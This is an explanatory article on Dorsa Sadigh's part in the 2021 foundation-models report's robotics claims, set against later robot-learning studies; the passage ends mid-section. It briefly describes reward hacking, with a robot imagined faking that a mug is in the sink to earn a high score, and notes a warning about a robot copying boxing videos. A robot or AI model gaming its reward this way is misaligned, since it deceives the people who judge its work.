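# Dorsa Sadigh and the robotics claims of "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"

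## What the 2021 report said about robots, and Sadigh's part in it

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on a very large and varied body of data, then adapt to many different tasks. The early examples mostly dealt with language. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and people then found that they could get it to do many other tasks by describing what they wanted. This kind of training, called self-supervision, needs few or no human labels because the model's predictions are checked against words hidden from it in the text.

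*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, August 2021) introduced the term "foundation model". More than 100 people at Stanford University wrote the report, which is some 200 pages long and covers law, medicine, energy use and many other subjects. Dorsa Sadigh, who leads a Stanford laboratory that studies robots working with people, co-wrote its section on robots. Her laboratory's list of papers, Stanford ILIAD's *Publications*, includes her 2017 Berkeley doctoral thesis on "safe and interactive autonomy" and papers on self-driving cars that plan around their own effect on human drivers, but not the 2021 report.

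### Who wrote which part

The report grew out of an informal group that formed at Stanford in March 2021 and soon became the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Percy Liang, a computer scientist, conceived the framing and structure, and led the writing with Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student. The report has 26 sections in four parts (capabilities, applications, technology, society). A different subset of the authors wrote each section, and their names appear at its head.

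Sadigh is listed eighth of nine authors on section 2.3, about robotics, and fifth of six on section 2.5, about interaction, which covers how people will build and use applications of foundation models. Computer scientists commonly list students first and professors last, so her place near the end of the robotics list probably reflects seniority more than her share of the writing.

Bommasani and colleagues warned that "not all the views expressed in this report are held by all the ...". They added that discussion ran across sections, so the ideas in each came from more people than its author line names. It is therefore fair to say that Sadigh put her name to the joint text on robotics and on interaction, but not to credit her with a particular sentence in either or to assume that she agreed with the rest of the report.

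Section 4.9, on AI safety, warns that a robot that learns by mimicking people in videos might try to punch its human operators if the videos include boxing matches. A reader who knows that Sadigh, a prominent roboticist, was among the report's authors might well attribute this warning to her, but Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote the section. On the report's web page, Bommasani and colleagues ask people who cite a single section to add its number to the general reference, which does not show who wrote that section.

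### A mug, a sink and some terms

Suppose a robot arm has to move a mug from a kitchen counter into the sink. The arm's *policy* is the function that takes in the task and the latest camera image and returns the next small movement. A *reward function* scores how well the arm is doing. It might give no credit while the mug is on the counter, some once the gripper is holding it, and full credit when it is in the sink. The arm's *embodiment* is its body, meaning its joints, its gripper, the position of its cameras and how its controls work. A policy for this arm may be useless on another, since the same output could produce a different movement there.

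*Closed-loop control* means that the policy keeps reacting to the results of its own actions. It moves the arm a little, the camera takes a new picture, the policy picks the next movement from that picture, and so on until the mug is in the sink.

This loop is a large part of why robots are harder than text. When a language model trains on a fixed collection of documents, a wrong guess does not alter the next document. When the arm bumps the mug, it has to deal with a scene that its own mistake produced, perhaps one unlike any ever recorded. In its robotics section, "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" pointed out that research on language and vision had mostly avoided this problem because it relied mainly on large fixed datasets. It added that even a robot dataset as big as the ones for language and vision might be too small.

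### The argument about robots

The nine authors' goal was a "generalist" robot that could "cook a new meal in a new house, with a new kitchen". They wrote mainly about household robots that move around and handle objects, but they expected their argument to apply to factories, building sites and cars too. The argument has four premises.

1. Broad pretraining can make tasks easier to specify. A model that has learned from varied language, images and video could turn a person's loose description of a job into a score of how far the robot has got with it.
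2. Broad pretraining can make tasks easier to learn, across tasks, places and bodies. A robot that already has general knowledge of kitchens should need less practice, or fewer demonstrations, in a new one.
3. Researchers can obtain enough data of the right kind. Recordings of robots at work are scarce and not varied enough, so other sources would have to help.
4. Engineers can make the result safe, including in places that the robot has never seen and while it is still learning there.

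"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" presented specification and learning as opportunities, and data and safety as challenges, but its argument depends on all four. A robot that understands "make breakfast", the paper's running example, is useless if it has no data from which to learn how to fry an egg, or if it breaks the stove while frying one.

They were also cautious in their claims. They wrote that such models "may" generalize to new instructions and "could" make adaptation more efficient. Turning descriptions into reliable rewards was still an open problem, though one for which the models were "arguably" well suited. They also acknowledged that their field had not agreed on which kinds of data would be most useful. The section is hard to refute because it gives no success rate that a robot should reach, no quantity of data that would be enough and no date. Later experiments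 can show only whether each premise was broadly sensible and how much progress has been made.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" said that existing foundation models "will not suffice" for robotics. It called for new types, trained on a mixture of data that would include robots' own interaction with the physical world and videos of people doing things. It also questioned whether a single format would cover the field, because robotics problems vary in their inputs and required outputs, while almost any language problem can be framed as text in, text out.

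This does not seem to have ruled out building on the language and vision models of the day. In its discussion of data, "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" listed pretrained language and video models among the promising ways to close the gap between material on the web and a robot's own surroundings. The most natural reading is that existing models were not enough by themselves but might still be useful as components.

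### Users who shape their own models

The interaction section is mostly about software. It uses two terms from research on interfaces, the "threshold", which is how hard it is to build anything at all, and the "ceiling", which is how good the result can eventually be. The section predicts that foundation models will lower the threshold, because people with no training in machine learning could build a prototype by describing it in ordinary language. It also predicts that the ceiling will rise, because the models can generate new material and combine text with images and sound.

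The lower threshold leads to a bolder claim, that the line between developers and users might blur. In 2021 ordinary users almost never had the data, computing power and expertise to make a model that fitted their needs. Yet GPT-3 could already sort texts into categories from a few examples, or from just a written description of the categories. An online community could therefore agree on a description of what it does not want to see and get its own moderation filter, instead of relying on a general-purpose one that might suit another community better.

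The section's six authors added caveats. Some members of the community could use the same tool to silence others. The models were unpredictable, and people without expertise would find it harder than experts to tell what a model can and cannot do. The evidence all came from text or other software. Nobody had shown a householder reshaping a robot's behavior in this way, and the authors did not claim otherwise.

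"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" also mentions robots briefly outside its robotics section. It notes that a robotic tool designed for one group of people may fail for users with different abilities unless it can adapt to them quickly. It also expresses the hope that adapting to each user would help settle how much a person should control directly and how much the machine should do unasked. This is close to the first premise of the robotics section, since someone who can tell a robot in plain words how she likes a job done is shaping its behavior without being a developer. It is also close to Sadigh's earlier work. The robotics section lists choosing between pairs of options as one way a person might describe a task, citing a 2018 paper by Erdem Bıyık and Sadigh on learning reward functions from people's preferences.

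### Castles in the air

Stanford's new center held a workshop on foundation models on August 23 and 24, 2021. The agenda (Stanford CRFM, 2021) lists a ten-minute talk on the first day by Chelsea Finn, the last author of the robotics section, titled "Broad Robot Generalization Requires Broad Offline Data". It does not list Sadigh as a speaker. A panel that began within the hour included Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher at Berkeley, who attacked the idea of calling these models a foundation. "These models are castles in the air," he said. "They have no foundations whatsoever."

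In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), Malik called the idea of training big general models and then adapting them a good one, and recalled that his own group had helped pioneer pretraining for recognizing objects in images. But he rejected the suggestion that language models could be a template for all of AI. He subscribed to the "embodiment hypothesis" from cognitive science, which holds that intelligence develops as an agent perceives its surroundings and acts in them. A baby, for example, learns what "heavy" means partly by trying to lift things. On this view, a model that has only read about heavy things lacks *grounding*, because it has nothing to attach the word to. Malik allowed that he might be answering a stronger claim than the report was meant to make.

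The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related case in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), published in the online magazine The Gradient. They described giving GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis took this as a sign that the model did not understand what juice, pouring or drinking are. They argued that a foundation must be reliable, as an operating system is when it stores and retrieves files correctly practically every time. They saw no such reliability in models whose output is impressive one moment and absurd the next. They said a domestic robot would need a system that keeps track of what is in the house.

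Marcus and Davis also complained of a repeated assumption in the report that problems would somehow get solved. One of their examples was a sentence, from outside the robotics section, about adapting foundation models to help a surgical robot without explaining how. They also criticized a claim more closely connected to Sadigh, that foundation models "raise the ceiling for novel user interaction", which comes from the report's summary of the interaction section. They thought it sounded like Silicon Valley marketing. That criticism is partly fair. The full section names real tools for writing, making images and completing code, and it says that the models are hard to control, but it offers little about how developers would make them dependable beyond a list of techniques to investigate.

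The objection about grounding mostly does not apply to the robotics section, however. The section said that existing models would not be enough for robots, and it called for models that learn from physical interaction. It agreed with Malik on what was missing, but they may have differed on whether recordings can supply it. If grounding has to come from an agent's own perception and action, then a video of someone else frying an egg is a poor substitute for frying one. The section called for robot experience too, but it was openly enthusiastic about large existing collections of data, including videos of people, and expressed the hope that a model could get much of its general knowledge there. Nobody could settle this by argument in 2021, because it depends on how well robots perform after training on one kind of data or the other.

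Bommasani and Liang replied for the center on October 18, in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They quoted and accepted Malik's list of what AI needs, including perception, action in a physical world and commonsense physics. They answered that foundation models can be grounded and increasingly should be, and referred readers to the robotics section among others. As evidence that grounding was possible, they named CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions; MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech; and PIGLeT, which joined a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave. They also denied ever claiming that foundation models alone are the foundation of AI.

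These examples answer the charge that foundation models are only about text, but they are weaker evidence about action. CLIP and MERLOT learned from images and video that other people had made, and although PIGLeT comes closer to physics, none of the three was a model for controlling a robot. The reply offered a research plan, but not yet a result, for the part of Malik's objection that matters most to robotics. Marcus and Davis's demand for reliability also remained unmet, and reliability matters more for a robot that acts physically than for a model that writes stories.

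### Sadigh's slides of December 2023

Sadigh returned to the report two years later, on December 14, 2023, in a lunchtime panel with Magnus Egerstedt and Jonathan How at a control engineering conference in Singapore. The audience had reasons to doubt the report, since control engineers design the feedback systems that keep aircraft stable and motors at the right speed, and they are used to proving that their designs work. The panel was titled "Can GPT design your controller?", and its listing added the harder question of whether GPT could also prove the controller safe (IEEE CDC, *CDC 2023 Lunch Sessions*, 2023).

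Sadigh began her slides for the panel, *Foundation Models for Robotics*, by asking what it would take for control to go through the same transformation as language processing. She had asked a research workshop the same question about robotics that May, according to the slides in CPS-VO's *Fundamental Challenges in Robotics Workshop*. In the panel slides, she then cited the 2021 report for her definition of a foundation model and went straight to the case against such models.

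She introduced the view that control engineers need not pay attention to foundation models at all, calling it "One Perspective… maybe a compelling one." The argument was that robotics is much harder than predicting the next word, and that earlier attempts to pretrain a robot's vision had reached only 40–50% success on simple control tasks. On this view, there was no real sign of what she called combinatorial generalization, the ability to cope with new combinations of familiar things, and covering the physical world would take infinite data because it is continuous. Language models could help a robot plan the steps of a job, but engineers already knew how to do task planning, and it was doubtful that planning was the bottleneck. This objection is more practical than Malik's, which was about what language models lack in principle.

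She responded with the words "Let's Give Foundation Models a Chance" on a slide, followed by three questions: how to build one for robotics, how to use existing ones, and what to be careful about.

Under the heading of building, Sadigh mostly raised questions about data, such as whether robots should collect their own and whether better simulators were a feasible path. Unusually, one line gives her own view rather than a committee's, on whether researchers should curate the training data: "Dorsa thinks yes, but not everyone agrees."

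In 2021, Sadigh and her co-authors stressed the need for new types of models. By the end of 2023, her emphasis had changed, and she gave existing models their own heading. Under it, she asked how to adapt them from a few examples, how to use them as tools, and how to learn from human feedback. She also asked how models that already combine vision and language could become "physically and socially grounded". So she still saw grounding, the central point of Malik's objection, as unfinished work.

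She wrote only one question about what to be careful of, asking what the robotic counterpart is of the bias that researchers had found in GPT-3. She cited work by Abubakar Abid, James Zou and a colleague; Zou had spoken about anti-Muslim bias in language models at the Stanford workshop in 2021. The robotics section had covered a different harm, the damage a robot might do in an unfamiliar room. Bias in a robot's training data could plausibly lead to that as well, if the recordings all come from a few tidy laboratories and the robot is then used in a home kitchen.

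## Telling a robot what to do, in words and by video

The robotics section's first premise is that broad pretraining could help turn a person's description of a task into a score for the robot's attempts. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a model that would accept many kinds of description, such as a sentence, a picture of the finished job, a video of someone doing it, a choice between two attempts or a push on the robot's arm. Engineers would use the score to train the robot and to help find out where an attempt went wrong.

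They suggested that such a model could, for example, take an instruction in ordinary language and what the robot currently sees, and return a reward. They thought it might do this even for instructions and places absent from its training data, if it had learned from varied enough text and images.

Their example, "make breakfast", shows why this is hard. It means fried eggs, toast and orange juice to one person, and idlis (steamed rice cakes) with sambar and filter coffee to another. The model therefore has to work out what this person wants as well as judge from the camera image how close the robot has come. Even if it recognizes fried eggs very well, it could still reward the robot for cooking the wrong meal.

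Specifying a task is also separate from learning to do it. A restaurant critic can score an omelet without being able to make one, and a robot can learn to make one by copying demonstrations, without any score. So a robot's success at many tasks is not by itself evidence for the first premise. The most relevant experiments are those in which a model does the scoring, and Sadigh has co-written papers on several of them.

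### A language model as judge

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tested whether a language model can infer from a short description what a person wants an agent to do, and reward the agent for doing it. Sadigh was the last of the four authors. The experiments used software agents, not robots. The agents played simple games and negotiated, and they were trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and gradually does more of whatever earns reward.

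The user describes what she wants or gives a few examples only once, before training starts. A program then builds a prompt from four pieces of text: a description of the game, the user's description or examples, a record of what the agent did, and a question asking whether the agent did what the user wanted. GPT-3 answers yes or no. A second program turns the answer into a 1 or a 0, which the agent receives as its reward.

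One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent had to learn which offers its user would reject. One imagined user rejected anything under 30% of the money, another anything under 60%, and another anything but an even split. Given ten examples, GPT-3 did about as well as a small conventional model trained on them. Given one example and a short written explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the conventional model, which could not use explanations, got worse. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's labeling accuracy by about 32% on average.

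In the second test, users named a well-known goal, such as equality or the greatest total welfare, for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and gave no examples. The baseline was GPT-3 with no goal in the prompt. The third test was a negotiation over books, hats and balls that could last 100 steps. Users conveyed the bargaining style they wanted, such as stubborn or versatile, through three examples with explanations.

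| Game | Correct labels: baseline | Correct labels: GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy: baseline reward | Agent's accuracy: GPT-3 reward | Agent's accuracy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Games with a named goal | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

The agents in the second test did better than their judge because GPT-3 had to identify every outcome that met the goal, while an agent needed to find only one. An agent can also do worse than its judge. For the versatile style of negotiating, the conventional model labeled about as accurately as GPT-3, but only because it answered "no" 96% of the time and most of the negotiations were not versatile. An agent can learn very little from labels that are almost all negative.

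Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study with ten people, who chose their own styles and labeled three negotiations each. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated agents trained on their labels 3.72 on average, and agents trained on the reversed labels 1.56. This is probably the most relevant result for the breakfast problem, since nobody had written down a correct definition of "polite" or "ambitious" in advance. But the sample was small, and an agent trained to do the opposite of what someone asked for is easy to beat.

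The main obstacle to using this on a robot is producing a record of what the agent did. In a game, a short program can do this exactly. Nobody has such a program for a kitchen, where it would have to notice that the egg has stuck to the pan, so a robot's judge needs visual input. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow language, describes this kind of prompting as "confined to symbolic domains" and expensive to query.

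### Captions and a faucet

Some models available in 2021 could already compare pictures with words. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) reports that policies trained on a fixed set of recordings, with scores from existing models in place of a reward, were better than policies that simply imitated the recordings. This is some evidence against a strict reading of the statement that existing models "will not suffice".

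*Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2023) introduced Voltron, a system closer to the new type of model that the robotics section had called for. Five of the paper's seven authors, including Sadigh, were among the nine who wrote that section. Voltron learned from about 168,000 short captioned videos of people handling objects, with no robot data at this stage.

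During training, the system hides parts of one or two video frames, and the model has to fill them in. Sometimes the model gets the caption as a clue, and sometimes it has to work without the caption and write it too. Filling in pixels encourages the model to capture edges and textures, while writing captions encourages it to capture what someone is doing. A setting called alpha sets how often it writes the caption. At zero it always gets the caption, and at 0.5 it writes half the time.

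The caption helps the model even when it is predicting the hidden pixels. Suppose the visible part of a frame shows something black and curved above a wooden surface. The model has to allow for a bowl, a briefcase handle or the arm of a chair. If the caption mentions a black coffee mug, the model can concentrate on what the caption leaves out, such as the angle of the mug and the light on its side.

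Karamcheti and colleagues compared Voltron with two earlier methods, retrained on the same videos: MVP, which only learns to fill in missing pixels, and R3M, which learns to match frames with captions and with other frames close in time. The first of five tests was to find places where a suction gripper could pick up an object. Voltron's precision on its most confident 1% of predictions was 81%, against 61% for MVP and 41% for R3M. The second test was to find the object that a phrase describes in a cluttered scene. Voltron scored 89%, against 50% for MVP and 63% for R3M. Without captions in training, Voltron fell to 66% and 53% on these two tests, so the captions seem to account for much of its advantage.

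The gains in control were smaller. In a simulated kitchen, with 25 demonstrations per task, the single-frame version of Voltron succeeded 38% of the time when trained with captions and 33% without, a difference within the margin of error. On a real arm at a desk, with 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks, Voltron again did best. These results bear on the disagreement with Malik about whether recordings of other people can give a robot grounding. Such recordings can evidently help, but the robot still had to learn its movements from demonstrations on its own body.

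The fifth test most closely matched the 2021 claim about rewards. Karamcheti and colleagues played the model videos of a person and a robot opening a faucet, and measured the probability the model assigned to the words "opening the faucet" at each frame. The score rose when the hand touched the handle and when the water began to run, though nobody had trained the model for this. R3M and CLIP gave noisy scores. After the faucet was on, the score stayed high for the person but tapered off for the robot, and the researchers did not know why. A robot that learned from that score might turn the water off again. This test was the weakest evidence in the study because the researchers judged it by looking at the plotted scores and did not measure a success rate.

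### Shuffling the video

By 2024, general models could process a whole video and answer questions about it. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate what percentage of a task the robot had completed at each of 30 frames. Sadigh was seventeenth of 18 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind.

When given the frames in order, the model tends to produce steadily rising progress estimates whether or not the robot is getting anywhere, perhaps because the order alone makes progress look likely. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames, so that the model had to look at each one to judge how far the robot had got. They also told the model which frame came first, because many videos make equal sense backward. Without that information, the model could not tell a drawer opening from a drawer closing.

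They scored the model by sorting the frames by its estimates and measuring the rank correlation between that order and the true one. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The following example uses invented estimates for five frames of a robot successfully putting a mug in a sink.

| Frame in true order | What it shows | Estimate | Rank of estimate | Difference |
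|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mug on the counter | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Gripper reaching the mug | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper lifting the mug | 55% | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Mug above the sink | 45% | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | Mug in the sink | 100% | 5 | 0 |

A common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of frames. Here S is 2 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

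Now suppose the robot lifts the mug, drops it back on the counter and withdraws, and the model's estimates are 0%, 30%, 60%, 20% and 10%. Their ranks are 1, 4, 5, 3 and 2, S is 18, and the correlation is only 0.1. If the model had received the frames in order and given estimates of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% regardless of what they showed, the failed attempt would have scored a perfect 1.

However, the measure only shows whether the estimates are in the right order, not whether the robot finished the job. A robot that lifts the mug smoothly and then stops halfway might get estimates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which also give a correlation of 1. Ma and colleagues also noted that the measure works poorly for tasks such as wiping or stirring, because their frames have no single correct order.

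They tested the method on 1,000 recordings from 50 robot datasets. The correlations were mostly well above zero, while those of LIV, an earlier model built for the same purpose, were no better than random when the goal was given in words. Estimating each frame without the rest of the video also failed, averaging −0.08 on one dataset where the full method reached 0.74. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears, the median correlation was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the model was first given one solved example. Videos of people doing the task also helped as examples, which fits the 2021 hope that a model could combine different kinds of description.

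Ma and colleagues then used the estimates to train real robots. They started from human demonstrations and gave more weight to movements that were followed by a jump in estimated progress. Over seven tasks with ten trials each, this did better than plain imitation on four, the same on one and worse on two. The overall scores were about 57% and 54%, a small gain for so few trials. The two tasks where it did worse were opening a drawer and removing gears. The overhead camera could not show progress clearly in either, and the correlations were 0.09 and 0.19. Weighting by these poor estimates lowered success from 6 to 4 out of 10 on the drawer and from 7 to about 4.7 on the gears.

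### Teaching by talking

*Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024), on which Sadigh was the last of five authors, tested the interaction section's idea that users could shape systems themselves. A language model turns speech into a short program made of skills the robot already has. If a user asks the robot to "pack" the candy and it has no such skill, it asks her to explain. She might answer that it should pick up the candy, go above the bag and drop it, and "pack" then works for other objects too. If the robot cannot find the toy car, she clicks on it in the camera image. Eight people without expertise each assembled four gift bags with this system and with two restricted versions, one that could not learn and one that could learn only new combinations of skills. With the full system, they spent 22% less time supervising the robot, and its skills failed 67% less often.

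This is decent evidence for a modest form of the claim. Without writing code, the users extended what the robot could do, but they were teaching it to rearrange a small set of reliable skills around a few known objects. Grannen and colleagues found that language alone was not enough to teach a new movement or to identify a new object, and they expected the system to struggle with delicate work such as helping someone bathe. The user also has to do the explaining. *ProVox* (2025), a follow-up, adds a planner that suggests helpful actions during the job. Someone who wants idlis could teach such a robot what she means by breakfast if it already had the skills to make them.

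### When the score is wrong

Developers have kept trying to build the general reward model that the 2021 report imagined. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text, could score videos of robots attempting tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The benchmark covered 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot, and people had checked the reference scores. No model did well across all the tasks. Sadigh was not an author, but Finn and Liang were.

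Part of the problem is that robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so a model sees few examples of failure. Lee and colleagues created more by keeping the video of a successful attempt but changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a mug in the sink became an example of failing to put it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short to create partly completed attempts. Two fairly small models trained on the resulting data came first and fourth on the benchmark, ahead of much larger general models. Rewards from the larger one also trained a real robot better than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from people worked best.

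This supports the report's view that robots would need new models trained on robot data, at least for the general models available in January 2026. That ranking may already be out of date, because *Large Reward Models* (2026) presents another model of this kind and cites at least six more from 2025 and 2026.

Accuracy matters because the robot acts on the score. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between how accurately a model scored held-out videos and how well a robot did after learning from that model. But a robot in training searches for whatever scores highest, which can be something nobody wanted. This problem is known as reward hacking. For example, a robot might learn to hold the mug where it appears to be in the sink from the camera's angle. The robots in the study by Ma and colleagues had little opportunity for this because they learned from recordings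 of people doing the task properly. A robot that practices by itself has much more opportunity, and a model's accuracy on ordinary videos may not show how easily such tricks would earn high scores.

Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle whose wishes it should reflect. Kwon and colleagues could train an agent to bargain in the opposite style just by swapping the user's yes and no answers. Their competitive agents finished almost three points ahead of their partners on average, as the user had asked, but the partners had no say in the reward. In a shared kitchen, one person may want eggs and another idlis, and a reward model can score either breakfast once it has the instruction. None of these experiments had two people giving one robot conflicting instructions.

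## Training one policy for many robots, and finding the data

A score tells a robot how well it is doing, but the robot still has to learn the movements. For this, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that one model might learn a *joint distribution* over actions, sensor observations, rewards and other things worth recording. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of these things. Once a model has it, an engineer can fix some of the quantities and ask about the others. The robotics section listed three such questions, in which the vertical bar means "given":

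- **Dynamics**, p(future observations | actions, past observations): what will the robot see next if it makes this movement?
- **Policy**, p(actions | observations, goal): what should the robot do now to reach this goal?
- **Inverse reinforcement learning**, p(reward function | observations, actions): what was someone who acted like this probably trying to achieve?

Suppose we have 100 recordings of an arm reaching for a mug, with these invented results.

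| | Mug grasped | Mug knocked over |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reach | 45 | 5 |
| Fast reach | 15 | 35 |

The rows give the dynamics. A slow reach gets the mug 45 times out of 50, or 90% of the time, and a fast one gets it 30% of the time. The columns give the policy. Of the 60 recordings that ended in a grasp, 45 were slow, so a policy for grasping the mug would reach slowly 75% of the time. For the third question, suppose we see someone reach slowly, and had thought she was equally likely to want to grasp the mug or to knock it over. Slow reaches make up 75% of the grasps but only 12.5% of the knocks, so the probability that she wanted to grasp it is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.125), or about 86%.

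This policy still reaches fast a quarter of the time, although the same table shows that reaching slowly works far better. It reproduces what people did when they succeeded, which may not be the best thing to do. A robot that learns by imitation therefore depends heavily on how good its recordings are.

Bommasani and colleagues thought a model could learn the joint distribution by predicting its elements one after another, much as a language model predicts words. They hoped a robot with such a model would need only a few demonstrations to fry an egg the way a particular person likes it.

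### OpenVLA

*OpenVLA* (2024), the best-known test of this idea that Sadigh took part in, covers only the policy. It introduced a vision-language-action model of the same name, which takes a written instruction as its goal. Its 18 authors included Sadigh, listed fifteenth, and Karamcheti, Nair and Finn, who had also worked on the 2021 robotics section.

The model receives one camera image and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink". Two image encoders, one better at recognizing objects and the other at locating them, turn the image into lists of numbers. A small network converts these into the form that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, uses for words. Llama 2 then produces seven tokens. Tokens normally represent words or pieces of words, but these represent the gripper's next movement: three for shifting it, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing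 it.

To turn movements into tokens, the developers divided the range of each component into 256 equal bins. If sideways movements run from −2 to 2 centimeters, for example, each bin is about 0.16 millimeters wide, and a movement of 1 centimeter to the right falls in bin 192 (counting from zero). They ignored the most extreme 1% of movements at each end when setting the range, since a few outliers would have made every bin wider. Llama 2's vocabulary had only 100 spare places, so they overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. They could then train the model as they would on text, by having it predict the next token.

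The movements came from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 robot datasets that a large group of researchers, including Sadigh, had put into a common format. OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 of its more than 2 million recordings, which covered many kinds of robot. They kept only recordings of single arms filmed by at least one external camera. This is a lot of data for robotics but far less than the text used to train language models. The developers made 27 passes through the data in training, whereas language models are usually trained on theirs once or twice.

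They compared OpenVLA with RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters, on 29 tasks and two kinds of robot. OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher, although it was about an eighth of the size. The gain came from one kind of robot, and the models were about equal on the other. RT-2-X did better with objects and concepts that appear on the web but not in the robot data, probably because its developers had kept training it on web data alongside the robot data. OpenVLA was trained on cleaner data with almost three times as many robot recordings, and it used different image encoders, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.

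A second experiment bears more directly on the 2021 claim that pretraining would make new tasks easier to learn. The developers adapted OpenVLA to a new arm with 10 to 150 demonstrations of each task. They compared it with Diffusion Policy, which learned each task from scratch, and with a version of OpenVLA that had not been trained on the pooled robot data. For narrow tasks with one instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, learning from scratch worked as well or better. Pretraining helped when the robot had to act on the right object among several on the table. The version without robot pretraining did worse on these tasks, so pretraining on images and text alone does not account for the benefit.

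OpenVLA typically succeeded less than 90% of the time, and its movements were less smooth than Diffusion Policy's on delicate tasks. It was also slow, producing about six movements per second on a good consumer graphics card, while some two-armed robots need 50. Speed matters in closed-loop control, as the developers found when they compressed the model to save memory. One compressed version predicted recorded movements about as well as the original, but its success rate on a real robot fell from 71% to 58%. They attributed the drop to its speed of only 1.2 movements per second, on a robot whose training data was recorded at five per second. A smaller but faster version succeeded 72% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a successor that outputs continuous numbers instead of the bins.

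### Folding shirts with someone else's arms

OpenVLA's scores are now out of date. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, is a better guide to the field in 2026. Finn and Nair co-wrote the paper, but Sadigh did not. The model has about 5 billion parameters, fewer than OpenVLA, but its training data is much more varied and includes failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work and videos of people.

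Their most striking test was folding a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. Nearly all the folding data came from smaller, lighter arms, and none from the large ones. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were experienced at steering the smaller robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The model also changed its technique. People using the small robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but the model gripped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

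This strongly supports the 2021 hope that one model could adapt to new bodies. The hope was more modest than this result, since it allowed for some demonstrations on the new robot, and the model had seen none of this task on the large arms. However, the model had seen the large arms do other tasks, so the arms were not entirely new to it. Ai and colleagues reported success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, and of 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. They acknowledged that, with so much data, it is hard to be sure that a task is really unfamiliar.

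*Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study from Sadigh's laboratory with Sadigh as last author, gives a better idea of what makes transfer work. The researchers report that earlier attempts had mixed results, and that adding other robots' data often did little better than training on the target robot's data alone. They attribute this to images and control signals differing too much from one robot to the next.

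They therefore trained the policy to predict both the robot's movements and something that stays roughly the same across robot bodies. They tried boxes around the relevant objects, short phrases such as "move left and down", and the path the gripper will trace across the camera image. Two arms with different joints need different commands to carry a mug to the sink, but their grippers follow similar paths.

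In simulated kitchens, Sridhar and colleagues pretrained policies on three robots and adapted them to three others with 50 demonstrations per task. The paths generally helped most. On every task except turning on a faucet, the extra predictions also helped more as the other robots' data grew, adding 5 points without such data, 15 with 900 demonstrations per task and 19 with 3,000. The researchers then moved policies from simulation to two real arms. The simulated data alone improved task progress by 7%, and adding the extra predictions improved it by a further 28%.

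The approach worked worst for an arm whose gripper was absent from the earlier data. Even with 3,000 demonstrations per task from other robots, the policy performed well below one trained on 900 per task from that arm itself. The simulated robots also shared tasks, kitchens and camera positions, unlike the robots in real datasets. Transfer between arms with similar grippers therefore looks fairly well supported, but an arm with a quite different gripper may still need a good deal of its own data.

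### Robots that collect their own data

All these policies needed recordings, and Bommasani and colleagues called "collecting the right data" the key stumbling block, since the existing ones covered too few bodies, tasks and places. They listed several possible sources:

- people steering robots remotely or moving their arms by hand;
- robots practicing by themselves;
- videos of people, which later proved useful for pretraining;
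- existing collections of images and text;
- simulation.

They were particularly hopeful about practice. Since robots can act on their surroundings, they "should be able to generate targeted unlabeled data at scale".

Three years later, two of the section's nine authors published a test of this, with discouraging results. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), with Sadigh as last author, studied a simple method in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* People give some demonstrations, a policy learns from them, the robot practices with that policy, and the researchers add the robot's successful attempts to the training data.

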